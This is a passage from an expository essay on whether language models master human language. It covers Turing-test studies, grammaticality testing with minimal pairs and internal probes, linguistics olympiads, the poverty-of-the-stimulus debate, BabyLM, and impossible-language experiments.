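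When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while other readers were divided. The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and the experts came to prefer the machine's writing. For quality of writing, the odds ratio rose from 0.13 to 1.87, where 1 means no preference and higher numbers mean a preference for the machine. The extra training also removed most of the clichés and other features typical of machine prose. The best detectors flagged 97 per cent of the original machine passages but only 3 per cent of the new ones. This suggests that the traces in GPT-5's ordinary answers come from how developers train models to talk, and that different training can remove them.

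A 450-word passage can be good without a plot to keep track of, so the study does not show whether a machine could sustain a novel. It also would not have satisfied Jefferson, who wanted a machine to write its sonnet because of emotions it felt. But the study does give readers less reason to be confident that they can recognise a machine by its bad prose.

### Where machines still fall short

A model that does well in Finnish may still do badly in other languages. In March 2025 an essayist at The Hinternet (2025) found ChatGPT good at analysing Russian and Latin sentences but nearly useless with Karakalpak and Chuvash, two Turkic languages with far less written material. It sometimes gave examples in Turkish and presented them as the language requested. The Chinese model DeepSeek was already significantly better with such languages, so the problem was at least partly due to developers' choice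 of training data. The essayist expected AI to handle well-written Karakalpak competently by 2027.

The essay argues that a language model would not master the language people use in their daily lives. Twin boys, for example, call cows "bows" to see their mother's face change, and a couple in bed say they are "cleepy", which means something like "I'm sleepy, and I love you". The essay treats such play as the essence of language, and the minutes of a board meeting as a late and specialised use of it. Nobody can train a model on these private languages because they have not been written down.

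That's true, but a stranger who overheard "cleepy" wouldn't understand it either, and would have to learn it from the couple. A fairer question is whether a machine with access to someone's private speech could learn to use it convincingly. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa et al., 2026) describes a system that imitated one of its authors, using ten years of that author's personal messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted with the author and the system, and 13 identified the author correctly. In another ten rounds, the system competed against the author's friends at impersonating the author, and the judges preferred the system in seven.

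Neither result differs reliably from guessing. Thirteen out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of about 43 to 82 per cent, so the friends may have been quite good at this. Players were also given a set topic, such as rescuing an elephant from a skyscraper, to prevent questions like what someone had given as a birthday present. This left private jokes less chance to matter than in ordinary conversation between friends. In a related study that Wellyanto and colleagues describe, acquaintances ranked possible replies by how plausibly they came from someone they knew. Current methods failed to convince these acquaintances but did much better with strangers.

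Language models may also struggle to talk about the experience of having a body. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model could use the slang and state the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In the San Diego test, however, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify a machine, perhaps because people have written much more about falling in love than about being afraid on a cliff.

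Spoken conversation remains a bigger obstacle. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a Turing test of systems that speak. Judges correctly identified 84 per cent of the dialogues between a human and a machine as such. They also identified 70 per cent of the dialogues between two humans, so they weren't simply suspicious of everybody. Landgrebe and Smith's standard for emulating dialogue requires speech, and the systems in this test failed to meet it. The paper appeared in February 2026, and newer systems may do better.

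These studies also did not test the other part of the standard, that a conversation can go on for any length of time. Some evidence suggests that models do worse at tasks when the conversation has more turns. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave the models of early 2025 the same tasks either all at once or in pieces spread over several turns. Performance was on average 39 per cent worse when the tasks came in pieces. The models tended to guess too early what the user wanted and then stick to the guess. Small talk with a stranger would hardly reveal this fault, because neither side is trying to build on what was said ten minutes before.

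Turing tests are also badly suited to detecting whether models give similar answers across conversations. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers were variations on time as a river or time as a weaver. Anyone might say that time is a river, so a judge would have to compare hundreds of conversations to notice the repetition. This repetition gives some support to Carchidi's argument that a prompt controls a model's reply in a way that no situation controls a person's. It also matters in practice if a few such models write a large share of the world's letters, speeches and stories.

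### What passing shows

Rapaport, the critic of Landgrebe and Smith, thinks people conclude too much from the result. In his view there are only various tests resembling Turing's, and their outcomes depend heavily on the judge. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), he distinguishes credulous judges, who have a friendly chat and notice nothing wrong, from incredulous judges, who are experts probing for particular weaknesses. Language models have convinced credulous judges, including anyone who accepts a chatbot's answer without wondering where it came from, but have not generally convinced incredulous ones.

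Rapaport compares the test to a televised cooking contest. The winner is whoever pleases those judges most, and a judge who hates blue cheese may reject a dish that everyone else loves. Likewise, judges have no independent standard of intelligence to apply, so a verdict depends partly on the judge. The experiments support this, since the people who judged ELIZA human because it was rude, and the Finns who took slang as a sign of a human, were relying on their own expectations of machines.

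He also lists 18 things that an incredulous judge might look for, including initiative, memory of past conversations, concern for truth and the ability to carry out one's own plans. He believes that current models lack many of them, but warns that parts of the list may already be out of date. For example, he saw no evidence that models could make and carry out plans, but they now work as agents on software projects that would take a person a day or more.

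The list is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. Rapaport holds that a judge should consider only what a system produces, just as we judge other people without looking at their neurons. Yet he discounts the inferences that models appear to make, on the grounds that models have no reasoning module. If only output counts, the lack of a module matters only when the inferences are wrong. He does say that a model can infer a falsehood as easily as a truth, which a judge could check.

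Rapaport doesn't think that passing the Turing test makes a machine intelligent, or that failing it would make it safe to ignore the question. People will treat a fluent machine as intelligent whatever philosophers decide, and the danger is that they will then believe what it tells them. When he looked up the actor David Alan Grier, Google's AI summary described Grier as an American actor, comedian and associate professor of science and technology policy. The summary had combined two people with the same name, and a reader who didn't know that couldn't have spotted the error from the wording.

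## Do language models know grammar as people do?

The best language models now recognise and produce grammatical sentences about as well as people do, at least in English and other widely written languages. Researchers still disagree about whether anything inside a model resembles a person's knowledge of grammar.

A chat is a poor test of grammar, because both parties can keep to short, safe sentences. Linguists prefer sentences that anyone who doesn't know the rule would misjudge. They can ask a model whether such a sentence is grammatical, or compare the probabilities it gives to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In 2023 and 2024, two groups of researchers used these methods on much the same material and reached opposite conclusions.

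### How to compare probabilities

Linguists normally study people by asking them questions. Using probabilities is less straightforward, because a sentence can be very improbable without breaking any rule. In 1957 Chomsky pointed out that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, although it is nonsense and nobody was likely to say it. The same words in reverse order are not grammatical.

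Researchers avoid this problem by using minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical sentences, one of which breaks a rule. One such pair is "The critics who praised the actor were drunk" and "The critics who praised the actor was drunk". The verb has to agree with "critics", but the nearest noun is "actor", so a program that relied only on neighbouring words would tend to choose "was".

Both sentences begin with the same six words, so the probability of that part cancels out. To use invented numbers, suppose a model gives "were" a probability of 0.12 as the next word and "was" 0.02. Suppose it then gives "drunk" 0.001 after "were" and 0.0012 after "was". The ratio of the two sentences' probabilities is

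$$\frac{0.12\times 0.001}{0.02\times 0.0012}=5$$

The good sentence is five times as probable as the bad one, so the model passes. Researchers often use surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability, which here is about 1.61 higher for the bad sentence. A model's score on a full test is the share of pairs it passes, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

The method has spread from English to more than a hundred languages, according to *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026). Its weakness is that the test's makers have to decide which sentence is correct, and native speakers sometimes disagree with them.

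### Eighty sentences, tested twice

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. Half of the sentences were grammatical, and they asked about each one ten times. One of the ungrammatical sentences, slightly shortened, was "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired was stolen later". It lacks a verb for what the athlete did with the trophy.

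The models were right only 57 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent of their answers were "yes". Half the sentences were good, so the models must have accepted about 82 per cent of the good sentences and about two thirds of the bad ones. They also often changed their answers when asked again. Eighty native speakers did much better on the bad sentences and were more consistent. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learnt the relevant rules.

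In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) gave each of the 80 sentences a partner to make a minimal pair, then compared the two sentences' probabilities. The models now got nearly everything right except sentences with one clause in the middle of another, like the one about the trophy. People had scored 47 per cent on those, slightly worse than guessing. The differences in surprisal also predicted people's answers fairly well. The more surprising a sentence was compared with its partner, the fewer people had accepted it.

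The methods disagreed because the question "Is this sentence grammatically correct?" tests more than grammar. The answer also depends on how the model interprets "grammatically correct" and whether it is biased towards "yes". Such a bias leads to wrong answers about bad sentences but needn't affect a comparison between two sentences. These early models apparently had knowledge that they couldn't report. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) recounts that a 2025 study by Song and colleagues found the same in models trained to converse and called it the "inarticulate gap".

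Hu and colleagues also repeated the original question but told the models to answer C for correct or N for not correct, as people had done. Both versions of GPT-3 still scored near chance, but the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. Critics pointed out that the 80 sentences were online by then, so the newer models might have seen them in training.

Beating people on this test also meant agreeing with the researchers' labels, some of which were doubtful. For example, 43 per cent of people accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the researchers had labelled as wrong.

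More recent tests don't depend on those 80 sentences. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) describes a test in ten varied languages. Modern models gave judgements like people's, although open models, which anyone can download, did significantly worse. *Clause Encounters of the Third Kind* (2026) reports a small test of correcting grammar, in which GPT-5 scored 39 out of 39, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 38. The older GPT-4o also scored 38, so the test was too easy to show which models are better.

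### One sentence at a time

The 2023 team objected in *Reply to Hu et al* (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) that the retest held people and models to different standards. People had judged one sentence at a time, but the models had only been tested on pairs. The team argued that if probability reflects grammar, some cut-off in probability should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best cut-off they found sorted only about 60 per cent of the sentences correctly.

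Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explained why a cut-off should be expected to fail. The probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to want to say such a thing, as well as on its grammar. If $s$ is the sentence, $m$ a message that someone might want to express, and $g$ whether they express it grammatically, then

$$P(s)=\sum_{m,g}P(s\mid m,g)\,P(g\mid m)\,P(m)$$

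One of the paper's examples compares "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". Suppose that one sentence in ten million says that some man went to the store himself, that one in a hundred billion says the same of a woman called Cordelia, and that people write "herself" for "himself" once in a thousand times. The ungrammatical sentence then has a probability of $10^{-7}\times 10^{-3}=10^{-10}$, and the grammatical one about $10^{-11}$. The ungrammatical sentence is ten times as probable because few people are called Cordelia, but it is about a thousand times less probable than its own correct version, "He went to the store himself".

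Similarly, GPT-2 gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". People rarely have reason to mention more than one moon.

Sentence length is also a problem, because each extra word multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below 1. As a result, any short ungrammatical sentence is more probable than some long grammatical ones.

The researchers tested their account on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. On the English pairs, GPT-2 and a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, scored the good sentence higher about 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers mixed all the English sentences together, a randomly chosen good sentence outscored a randomly chosen bad one at most 75 per cent of the time, even after they adjusted the scores for sentence length and word frequency.

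This defence of minimal pairs is convincing. A model can have learned the grammar even if no probability cut-off separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. But the critics were right that people can notice an ungrammatical sentence without a second sentence for comparison. If models can also classify single sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, they must encode some information about grammar besides the sentence's total probability.

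### Parse trees and five-year-olds

Three of the critics went on to test a newer model, with colleagues including Gary Marcus. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, gave 26 prompts to o3-mini-high, a small OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. It could work out whom a pronoun referred to, but it had trouble with tasks that depended more on sentence structure:

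- It accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb to say what the nurse did to the doctor.
- It accepted "More women have finished university than he has", which sounds fine until one tries to say what it means.
- Asked for a sentence that was unmistakably ungrammatical, it wrote one that was bizarre but grammatical.
- It correctly rejected 11 ungrammatical sentences, but also rejected three of five that the researchers considered grammatical.

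The paper concludes that deep learning, the method behind language models, has reached a limit that more computing power alone won't easily overcome. It also calls handling such structures a core component of general AI, so if the conclusion is right, general AI may be further off than chatbots' fluency suggests.

Some of these failures look like mistakes people make. People did worse than chance on sentences with the same structure as the one about the doctor, and sentences like the one about university are well known for fooling people. One of the sentences counted as grammatical was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul". The researchers defend it by saying that Saul might be a pet or a robot offered as a prize, but many people would probably reject it. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few sentences and had no human scores for comparison.

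The failure to write an ungrammatical sentence is harder to excuse, since a person can do it by listing random words.

The model also failed to draw a correct parse tree for the sentence about the doctor. A parse tree is a diagram that shows how words group into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. The psychologist Gary Lupyan, who had worked on the 2024 retest, calls this argument absurd. In *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025), he writes that his five-year-old uses language very well but can't draw a parse tree or explain what makes a sentence ungrammatical. "What counts is use!" he writes. He thinks that if a model can pass the Turing test without conforming to a particular theory of syntax, that is a problem for the theory.

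He is right about the tree diagrams. Most adults couldn't draw one either, and Murphy and colleagues concede that the drawing tool may have been the problem. But people can notice a missing verb without a diagram, so his reply doesn't address the rest of their evidence.

Lupyan also reports an informal experiment in which adults and GPT-5 wrote grammatical sentences that were as meaningless as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Readers found the two sets about equally meaningless. This counts against the claim that models can't separate grammar from meaning. However, o3-mini-high had also produced grammatical nonsense, and did so by mistake when asked for something ungrammatical.

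His preliminary tests of base models may help explain the mistake. The models could write implausible sentences, such as one about a cat barking at a dog, but struggled to write ungrammatical ones. After a little further training, they seemed able to treat grammar and meaning separately on request, even though its examples included no judgements about grammar. That would make sense if next-word training teaches the model grammar and the later training teaches it to answer questions about grammar.

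Researchers could easily check how much of Murphy and colleagues' evidence still holds by giving the same prompts to current models and ordinary speakers, and having people judge the answers without knowing which came from the models.

### Doing a linguist's work

Lupyan's five-year-old lacks metalinguistic ability, the ability to analyse language itself. People develop it later than ordinary speech, and a language model could speak perfectly well without it, though some models do have it.

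*Large linguistic models* (Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes, 2023) gave four models the kind of exercises that linguistics students do. A later version added o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 that was among the first to reason at length before answering. The 120 exercises consisted of 90 sentences to analyse and 30 small invented languages. The researchers wrote all of them for the study, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the work by majority vote.

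One of the sentences was "Eliza wanted her cast out". It can mean that Eliza wanted her plaster cast removed or that she wanted some woman expelled. All four models described the sentence as ambiguous, but only o1 drew acceptable trees for both meanings.

In another exercise, the model o1 had to add one more nested clause to "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented". It produced "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented". This is very hard to read but grammatical: Nietzsche admired a philosopher, who wrote prose, which expressed a worldview. People hardly ever write such sentences, so the model is unlikely to have copied the pattern from many examples.

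Each invented language was a list of 40 words that followed a hidden rule about sounds. One list included "affo", "uvvilis" and "amessi". The rule was that consonants such as "f", "v" and "s" double between two vowels, so the "s" at the end of "uvvilis" stays single. Only o1 found this rule. GPT-4 came close, but added a condition about stress that the list didn't support.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the hardest parts of the exercises.

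| Task | o1 | Best of the other three models |
|---|---|---|
| Draw trees for both meanings of an ambiguous sentence | 63 | 33 |
| Draw a tree for a sentence with repeated embedding | 87 | about 36 |
| Show where a word moved from, as in "When do you think she will arrive?" | 93 | 27 |
| State where a sound rule applies | 63 | below 14 |

Murphy and colleagues set different tasks, which may explain why their findings seem to conflict with these scores. Beguš and colleagues asked for the trees as computer code, which avoids any trouble with a drawing tool. They also mostly gave o1 well-formed sentences to analyse, whereas Murphy and colleagues spent much of their study asking a model to detect or create faults. A model may be good at analysing sentences but poor at detecting or creating faults. Even so, o1 got more than a third of the ambiguity trees wrong.

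Linguistics olympiads provide harder problems. These contests for school pupils began in the Soviet Union in 1965, according to *The Linguistics Olympiads* (2026). Contestants get a few sentences or words in a language they don't know and have to work out how it works. In a very easy invented example, "kano lu" means "the dog sleeps", "kanori lu" means "the dogs sleep" and "mepu ta" means "the child eats". The contestant has to translate "the children eat" as "mepuri ta". Real problems involve many interacting rules. *LingBench++* (2025) describes LingOly, a collection used to test models, which has 1,133 puzzles from the British olympiad in more than 90 languages, most of which have little written material.

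Until recently, even the best models did poorly on such problems. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) tested models on completely new problems from the 2026 individual contest of the International Linguistics Olympiad, in collaboration with the organisers. The leading companies' closed models now did well. Open models did far worse, and mostly failed when computing resources were limited.

This is good evidence that the closed models can work out unfamiliar grammatical rules from a few examples, because there were no published solutions to remember. It is weaker evidence about how they use English, since a linguist can work out a language's rules from a page of examples without being able to speak it.

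### Looking inside

Researchers can also look for grammatical knowledge in a model's internal activity. As a model processes a sentence, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with many dimensions. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) studied 25 open models, the largest with 14 billion weights, to see whether grammatical and ungrammatical sentences end up in different parts of that space.

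They used a very simple test, called a probe. It takes the average position $\mu_1$ of some grammatical sentences and the average position $\mu_0$ of some ungrammatical ones, and finds the direction from one to the other:

$$\theta=\mu_1-\mu_0$$

The probe classifies a new sentence at position $x$ as grammatical when $\theta\cdot x>0$. Suppose there were only two dimensions, and the average position was (2, 1) for grammatical sentences and (−2, −1) for ungrammatical ones. The direction $\theta$ would be the first average minus the second, or (4, 2). A new sentence at (1, −1) would score 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 2, so the probe would classify it as grammatical.

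Li and Kim built a probe for each model from sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook, then tried it on 67 sets of quite different sentences, each set testing one rule. On 63 of the 67 sets, the best model's probe did clearly better than one built from shuffled labels. The smallest model's probe did so on only nine. Further experiments showed that the signal first appears where the sentence goes wrong, such as at "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump".

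The probe might have been detecting improbable sentences instead of ungrammatical ones. To check, the researchers built new probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe that tracked only probability would give the wrong answers. Accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points in any model.

The probes also picked up properties such as whether a sentence was plausible or true, but in about 11 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent for other grammatical rules. The signal therefore seems to be mostly about grammar, mixed with a more general sense of whether a sentence is acceptable, and people's judgements are mixed in a similar way.

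Probing partly answers the objection about single sentences, because a probe needs no partner sentence. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a probe distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences more accurately than probabilities did, both with and without minimal pairs. A probe trained on English sentences also worked on other languages. These results are strong evidence against the linguist Roni Katzir's 2023 claim that the distinction between what is likely and what is grammatical is "entirely foreign" to language models.

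However, a probe can find information that the model never uses. Li and Kim mention other research that traced differences in probability to a small number of units inside models, which suggests that models use some of what they represent about grammar. A more direct test would shift a model's internal state along the probe's direction while it writes and check whether its grammar gets worse while its meaning stays the same.

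Even a signal that the model uses might not be a grammar like ours. A smoke alarm can reliably detect a fire without representing what is burning. Murphy and colleagues think that models mainly track relations between words in a sequence and are much worse at representing phrases inside phrases. Lupyan cites recent studies suggesting that models do learn this layered structure in some form. The two views predict different mistakes, especially in long or strange sentences where word order is a poor guide to how the words group.

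Knowing which view is right would help engineers predict when a model will misread a complicated contract clause. It matters less for the argument from language, because a general AI has to get the grammar right but doesn't have to store it the way people do.

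## Does learning a language require something only humans are born with?

Machines can learn the grammar of a language without anything that only humans are born with, but the ones that do it well are trained on far more language than any child hears. How children learn grammar from so little is still unclear, and linguists disagree about whether language models can help explain it.

Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children couldn't learn grammar from the speech around them unless some of the grammar was inborn. If this were true of every possible learner, no machine without that inborn grammar could learn a language, and the argument from language would have the general reason it needs.

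### Too little evidence

Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, the stimulus being the speech a child hears. The standard example is how English speakers form yes/no questions. A child who hears "The actor is drunk" and "Is the actor drunk?" might learn either of these rules:

- Move the first "is" to the front.
- Move the "is" of the main clause to the front.

Both rules work for short sentences, but they give different results for "The actor who is singing is drunk". Moving the first "is" produces "Is the actor who singing is drunk?", which is wrong, while moving the main clause's "is" correctly produces "Is the actor who is singing drunk?" In experiments, children consistently follow the main-clause rule from about age four and a half.

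Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out the reasoning in five steps, which in plain words are:

1. A child has to pick the right rule from many candidates.
2. The speech the child hears doesn't rule out most of the wrong ones.
3. Children reliably pick the right one anyway.
4. It isn't obvious how a general-purpose learner could do this.
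5. So children must have inborn biases, specific to language, that guide them.

Chomsky's name for this inborn endowment is universal grammar.

Sentences that would settle the matter for a child are rare. One estimate puts them below 0.1 per cent of what adults say to children, and Yang and colleagues found 0.22 per cent in their own data. But a child who hears 5,000 sentences a day would still hear about five of them daily at 0.1 per cent, and eleven at 0.22 per cent.

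Other rules are harder to explain this way. English speakers shorten "want to" to "wanna" in "When do you want to laugh?" but not in "Who do you want to laugh?" Nobody tells children that "Who do you wanna laugh?" is wrong, yet by about age four they judge such sentences as adults do.

The weakest part of the argument is the move from step 4 to step 5. A general learner may be able to find the rule even if we can't see how. Children also hear plenty of indirect evidence. In "I like the actor who is singing" and "The actor who is singing fell over", the words "the actor who is singing" behave as a unit. A learner who noticed this would have a reason not to pull a word out of the middle of that unit.

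### What a successful machine would show

Language models test step 4, because nobody builds a grammar into them and networks of the same general design also learn to process images and sound. The best models now get English grammar right about as often as people do. At least one general learner can therefore master English with enough text, so the strong claim that none can is false.

It doesn't follow that children learn the same way. The computational linguist Philip Resnik makes this point with sharks, which detect prey by its electric field, and dolphins, which use echoes. A biologist who had studied only sharks would be wrong to assume that dolphins hunt like them.

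The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's whole approach, because they learn syntax purely from statistical relations between words. The linguist David Adger had said that no current theory explains how this could work. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) objects that Adger was talking about how people learn.

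Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who both study language with computers, take a milder view. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they argue that models don't replace linguistic theories but do show that a learner's biases can be softer and more general than Chomsky's followers assumed. A soft bias makes some grammars less likely without ruling them out.

For example, suppose a learner starts by believing that the main-clause rule is 99 times as likely as the first-"is" rule. It will form questions correctly from the beginning. But if it then hears seven sentences that are each twice as likely under the first-"is" rule, it will switch to that rule, because $2^7 = 128$ is more than 99. A learner with a hard bias would not switch, whatever it heard. Futrell and Mahowald accept that soft biases might be inborn, and even specific to language.

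*Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are "useless for linguistics" because they analyse strings of words, while the human mind builds hierarchical structures of thought. The paper adds that such analysis is not new, since the mathematician Andrei Markov studied the pattern of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913.

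Their weakest objection is that a model trained on strings can represent only strings. Futrell and Mahowald point out that children also receive a string, in their case of sounds, and nobody concludes that people can represent only sounds. We can't tell what a learner can work out just from the input it receives, and researchers have found signs of grammatical structure inside language models.

### What children hear and what models read

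Bolhuis and colleagues have a better case when they turn to the amount of data. Estimates of how many words a child has heard by the age of five range from about 6 million to 60 million. Current models typically train on trillions of words, according to Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. A child who heard ten million words a year would need 100,000 years to hear one trillion.

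Training a model on this much text can't show that a child's few million words are enough. Researchers can only test that by training models on as little language as children get, which is the aim of an annual competition, the BabyLM challenge. Since 2023, entrants have trained models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter version. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the organisers' 100-million-word collection for 2025, which includes 29 million words of conversation with children, as well as film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles.

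Entrants could do better by going over the same text many times, but children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times, so the organisers now limit entrants to about ten passes. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) also reports that no entry that learnt from pictures as well as text has beaten the organisers' baseline models. This is surprising if seeing things helps a lot in learning grammar, though blind children learn language well too.

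GPT-BERT, the best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, scored 81 per cent on the main grammar test, which uses minimal pairs, after training on 10 million words. It scored 86 per cent after training on 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 per cent, and their pooled answers score 96 per cent. GPT-BERT learns partly by filling in hidden words using the words on both sides. A GPT-2 model trained only to predict the next word scored 75 per cent after 100 million words.

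The 2026 challenge added a contest in which the 100 million words are split among English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that by September the best grammar score posted in any of these languages was 80.75 per cent, on the English test in the standard 100-million-word contest. It also describes a model trained only on French that scored 85.97 per cent on a similar test of Quebec French. Small models can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from as many words as a person might hear while growing up.

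They do much worse on the rules that Chomsky's argument is about. Yang and colleagues tested these with pairs such as "Will the man who did read the book leave?" and "Did the man who read the book will leave?" Across all the rules, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words chose the correct sentence 65 per cent of the time. On yes/no questions, it hardly beat guessing, and training on up to 100 million words didn't fix this.

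Other researchers have trained networks that do learn the main-clause rule. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2025 study by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues in which networks learnt the rule when trained to predict text. Earlier networks had been trained on the same sentences to turn statements into questions, and they had not learnt it. But Yang and colleagues note that most such successes used artificial sentences, in which the evidence for the rule may be clearer than in what children hear from their parents.

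The failures don't show that children have a universal grammar either. Yang and colleagues gave their models three kinds of helpful bias, two of them specific to language. The models' grammar improved in general, but not consistently on the rules in dispute. Bazin and colleagues seem right to conclude that current models have neither refuted Chomsky's argument nor shown that an inborn grammar is necessary.

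### Impossible languages

If universal grammar helps children by ruling out some grammars, there should be languages that people can't learn in the normal way. Linguists call these impossible languages. Their rules usually depend on counting words instead of on how words group into phrases.

*The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a 2023 New York Times essay by Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull, claimed that programs like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility". Their evidence for this was a 2020 experiment by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers on an older kind of neural network. They took it as a sign that such programs differ fundamentally from human minds. They allowed that general AI may arrive one day, but thought the understanding it promises couldn't come while these programs dominated the field.

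*Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) reports the first broad test. The researchers altered English text in various ways and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each version. One of their rules removes the ending of a present-tense verb and puts a marker four words later, S for singular or P for plural. "The actor forgets his lines on opening night" becomes "The actor forget his lines on opening S night". The marker splits "opening night" only because the count reaches four there. In a comparison version, the marker comes directly after the verb, as in "The actor forget S his lines on opening night".

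They measured learning by perplexity, which is based on surprisal (here with logarithms in base 2). For a text of $n$ words,

$$\text{perplexity}=2^{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}S(w_i)},\qquad S(w_i)=-\log_2 p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely words. A lower perplexity means better predictions. In the invented example "dogs chase cats", the three words had probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2. Their surprisals are about 6.64, 4.32 and 2.32, which average 4.43, so the perplexity is $2^{4.43}$, or about 21.5.

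In every comparison, perplexity was lowest for ordinary English or the version closest to it. It was highest for randomly shuffled sentences. Reversed sentences were only slightly harder than English, and the counting rule made even less difference. The models predicted the marker itself better when it came directly after the verb, but they also learned to predict it when it came four words later.

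Kallini and colleagues suggest that the models have a bias towards what they call information locality. In real languages, words that help predict each other tend to be close together, and shuffling moves them apart.

### Are impossible languages really harder for models?

Bowers and Mitchell (2025) replied in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the experiment mostly supports Chomsky. They point out that the hardest language had no word order to learn. The next hardest used a different arbitrary order for each sentence length, so the model was in effect learning many languages at once. They say models learnt several of the others almost as easily as English. Futrell and Mahowald answer that every altered version was still harder than English.

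A learner who knew English and the counting rule perfectly could put every marker back beside its verb, so the altered text would be no less predictable than the original. The same is true of reversal and any other change that a reader can undo. A gap in perplexity after such a change therefore shows that one form is harder for the learner. Random shuffling is different because five different words have 120 possible orders, and nobody could predict which order would come next.

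The linguist Tim Hunter found another problem, which Leivada and colleagues describe. The counting rule separates the marker from its verb, while the comparison version keeps them together, so the models may have had trouble with distance rather than counting. Real languages separate related words too. In "She threw the old costume out", "out" belongs with "threw", and it can follow an object of any length. A fairer experiment would compare the counting rule with a rule that puts the marker after a whole phrase.

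In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), Ziv, Lan and Chemla repeated the test with GPT-2 models in nine languages, altering each language in six ways. The real language was easier for the models to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons. If the real and altered versions were equally likely to be easier, a split at least this uneven would occur 89 per cent of the time. Russian and Italian had higher perplexities than any altered version of the other seven languages, so perplexity can't be a direct measure of whether people can learn a language.

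This is good evidence that the earlier result isn't robust, but the tally gives every comparison equal weight. One of the six changes swaps the first and third words of each sentence, which leaves most of the text unchanged, so close results were likely regardless of the model's biases. Ziv and colleagues also used different training settings and a different way of splitting text into tokens, and they admit that this could have affected the results.

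Another small experiment, in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), points the other way. A GPT-2 model's average penalty was 0.83 on natural text and 1.81 on reversed text. This gap is far larger than the one Kallini and colleagues found for reversal, but it comes from a single training run for each version.

All these experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with models of up to 14 billion weights. The table shows how much higher, in per cent, each model's perplexity was on altered English than on the matching unaltered version.

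| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9 | 13.2 | 1.2 |
| Last part of the sentence reversed | 9.9 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| A fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3 | 36.6 | 17.0 |
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 91.8 | 39.3 |

The gaps shrink as the models get larger for changes that a reader can undo, as one would expect of learners getting closer to perfect. For random shuffles, the gap tends to grow with size within each family of models. The largest model learned the counting rule almost as easily as the version with the marker beside the verb, which looks like partial support for Chomsky's claim.

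However, the larger models had already been trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues trained them on the altered versions. The experiment was therefore more like teaching pig Latin to an English speaker than raising a child on it. Training a large model from scratch on only the altered language would give a much clearer answer, and a program could easily alter the text.

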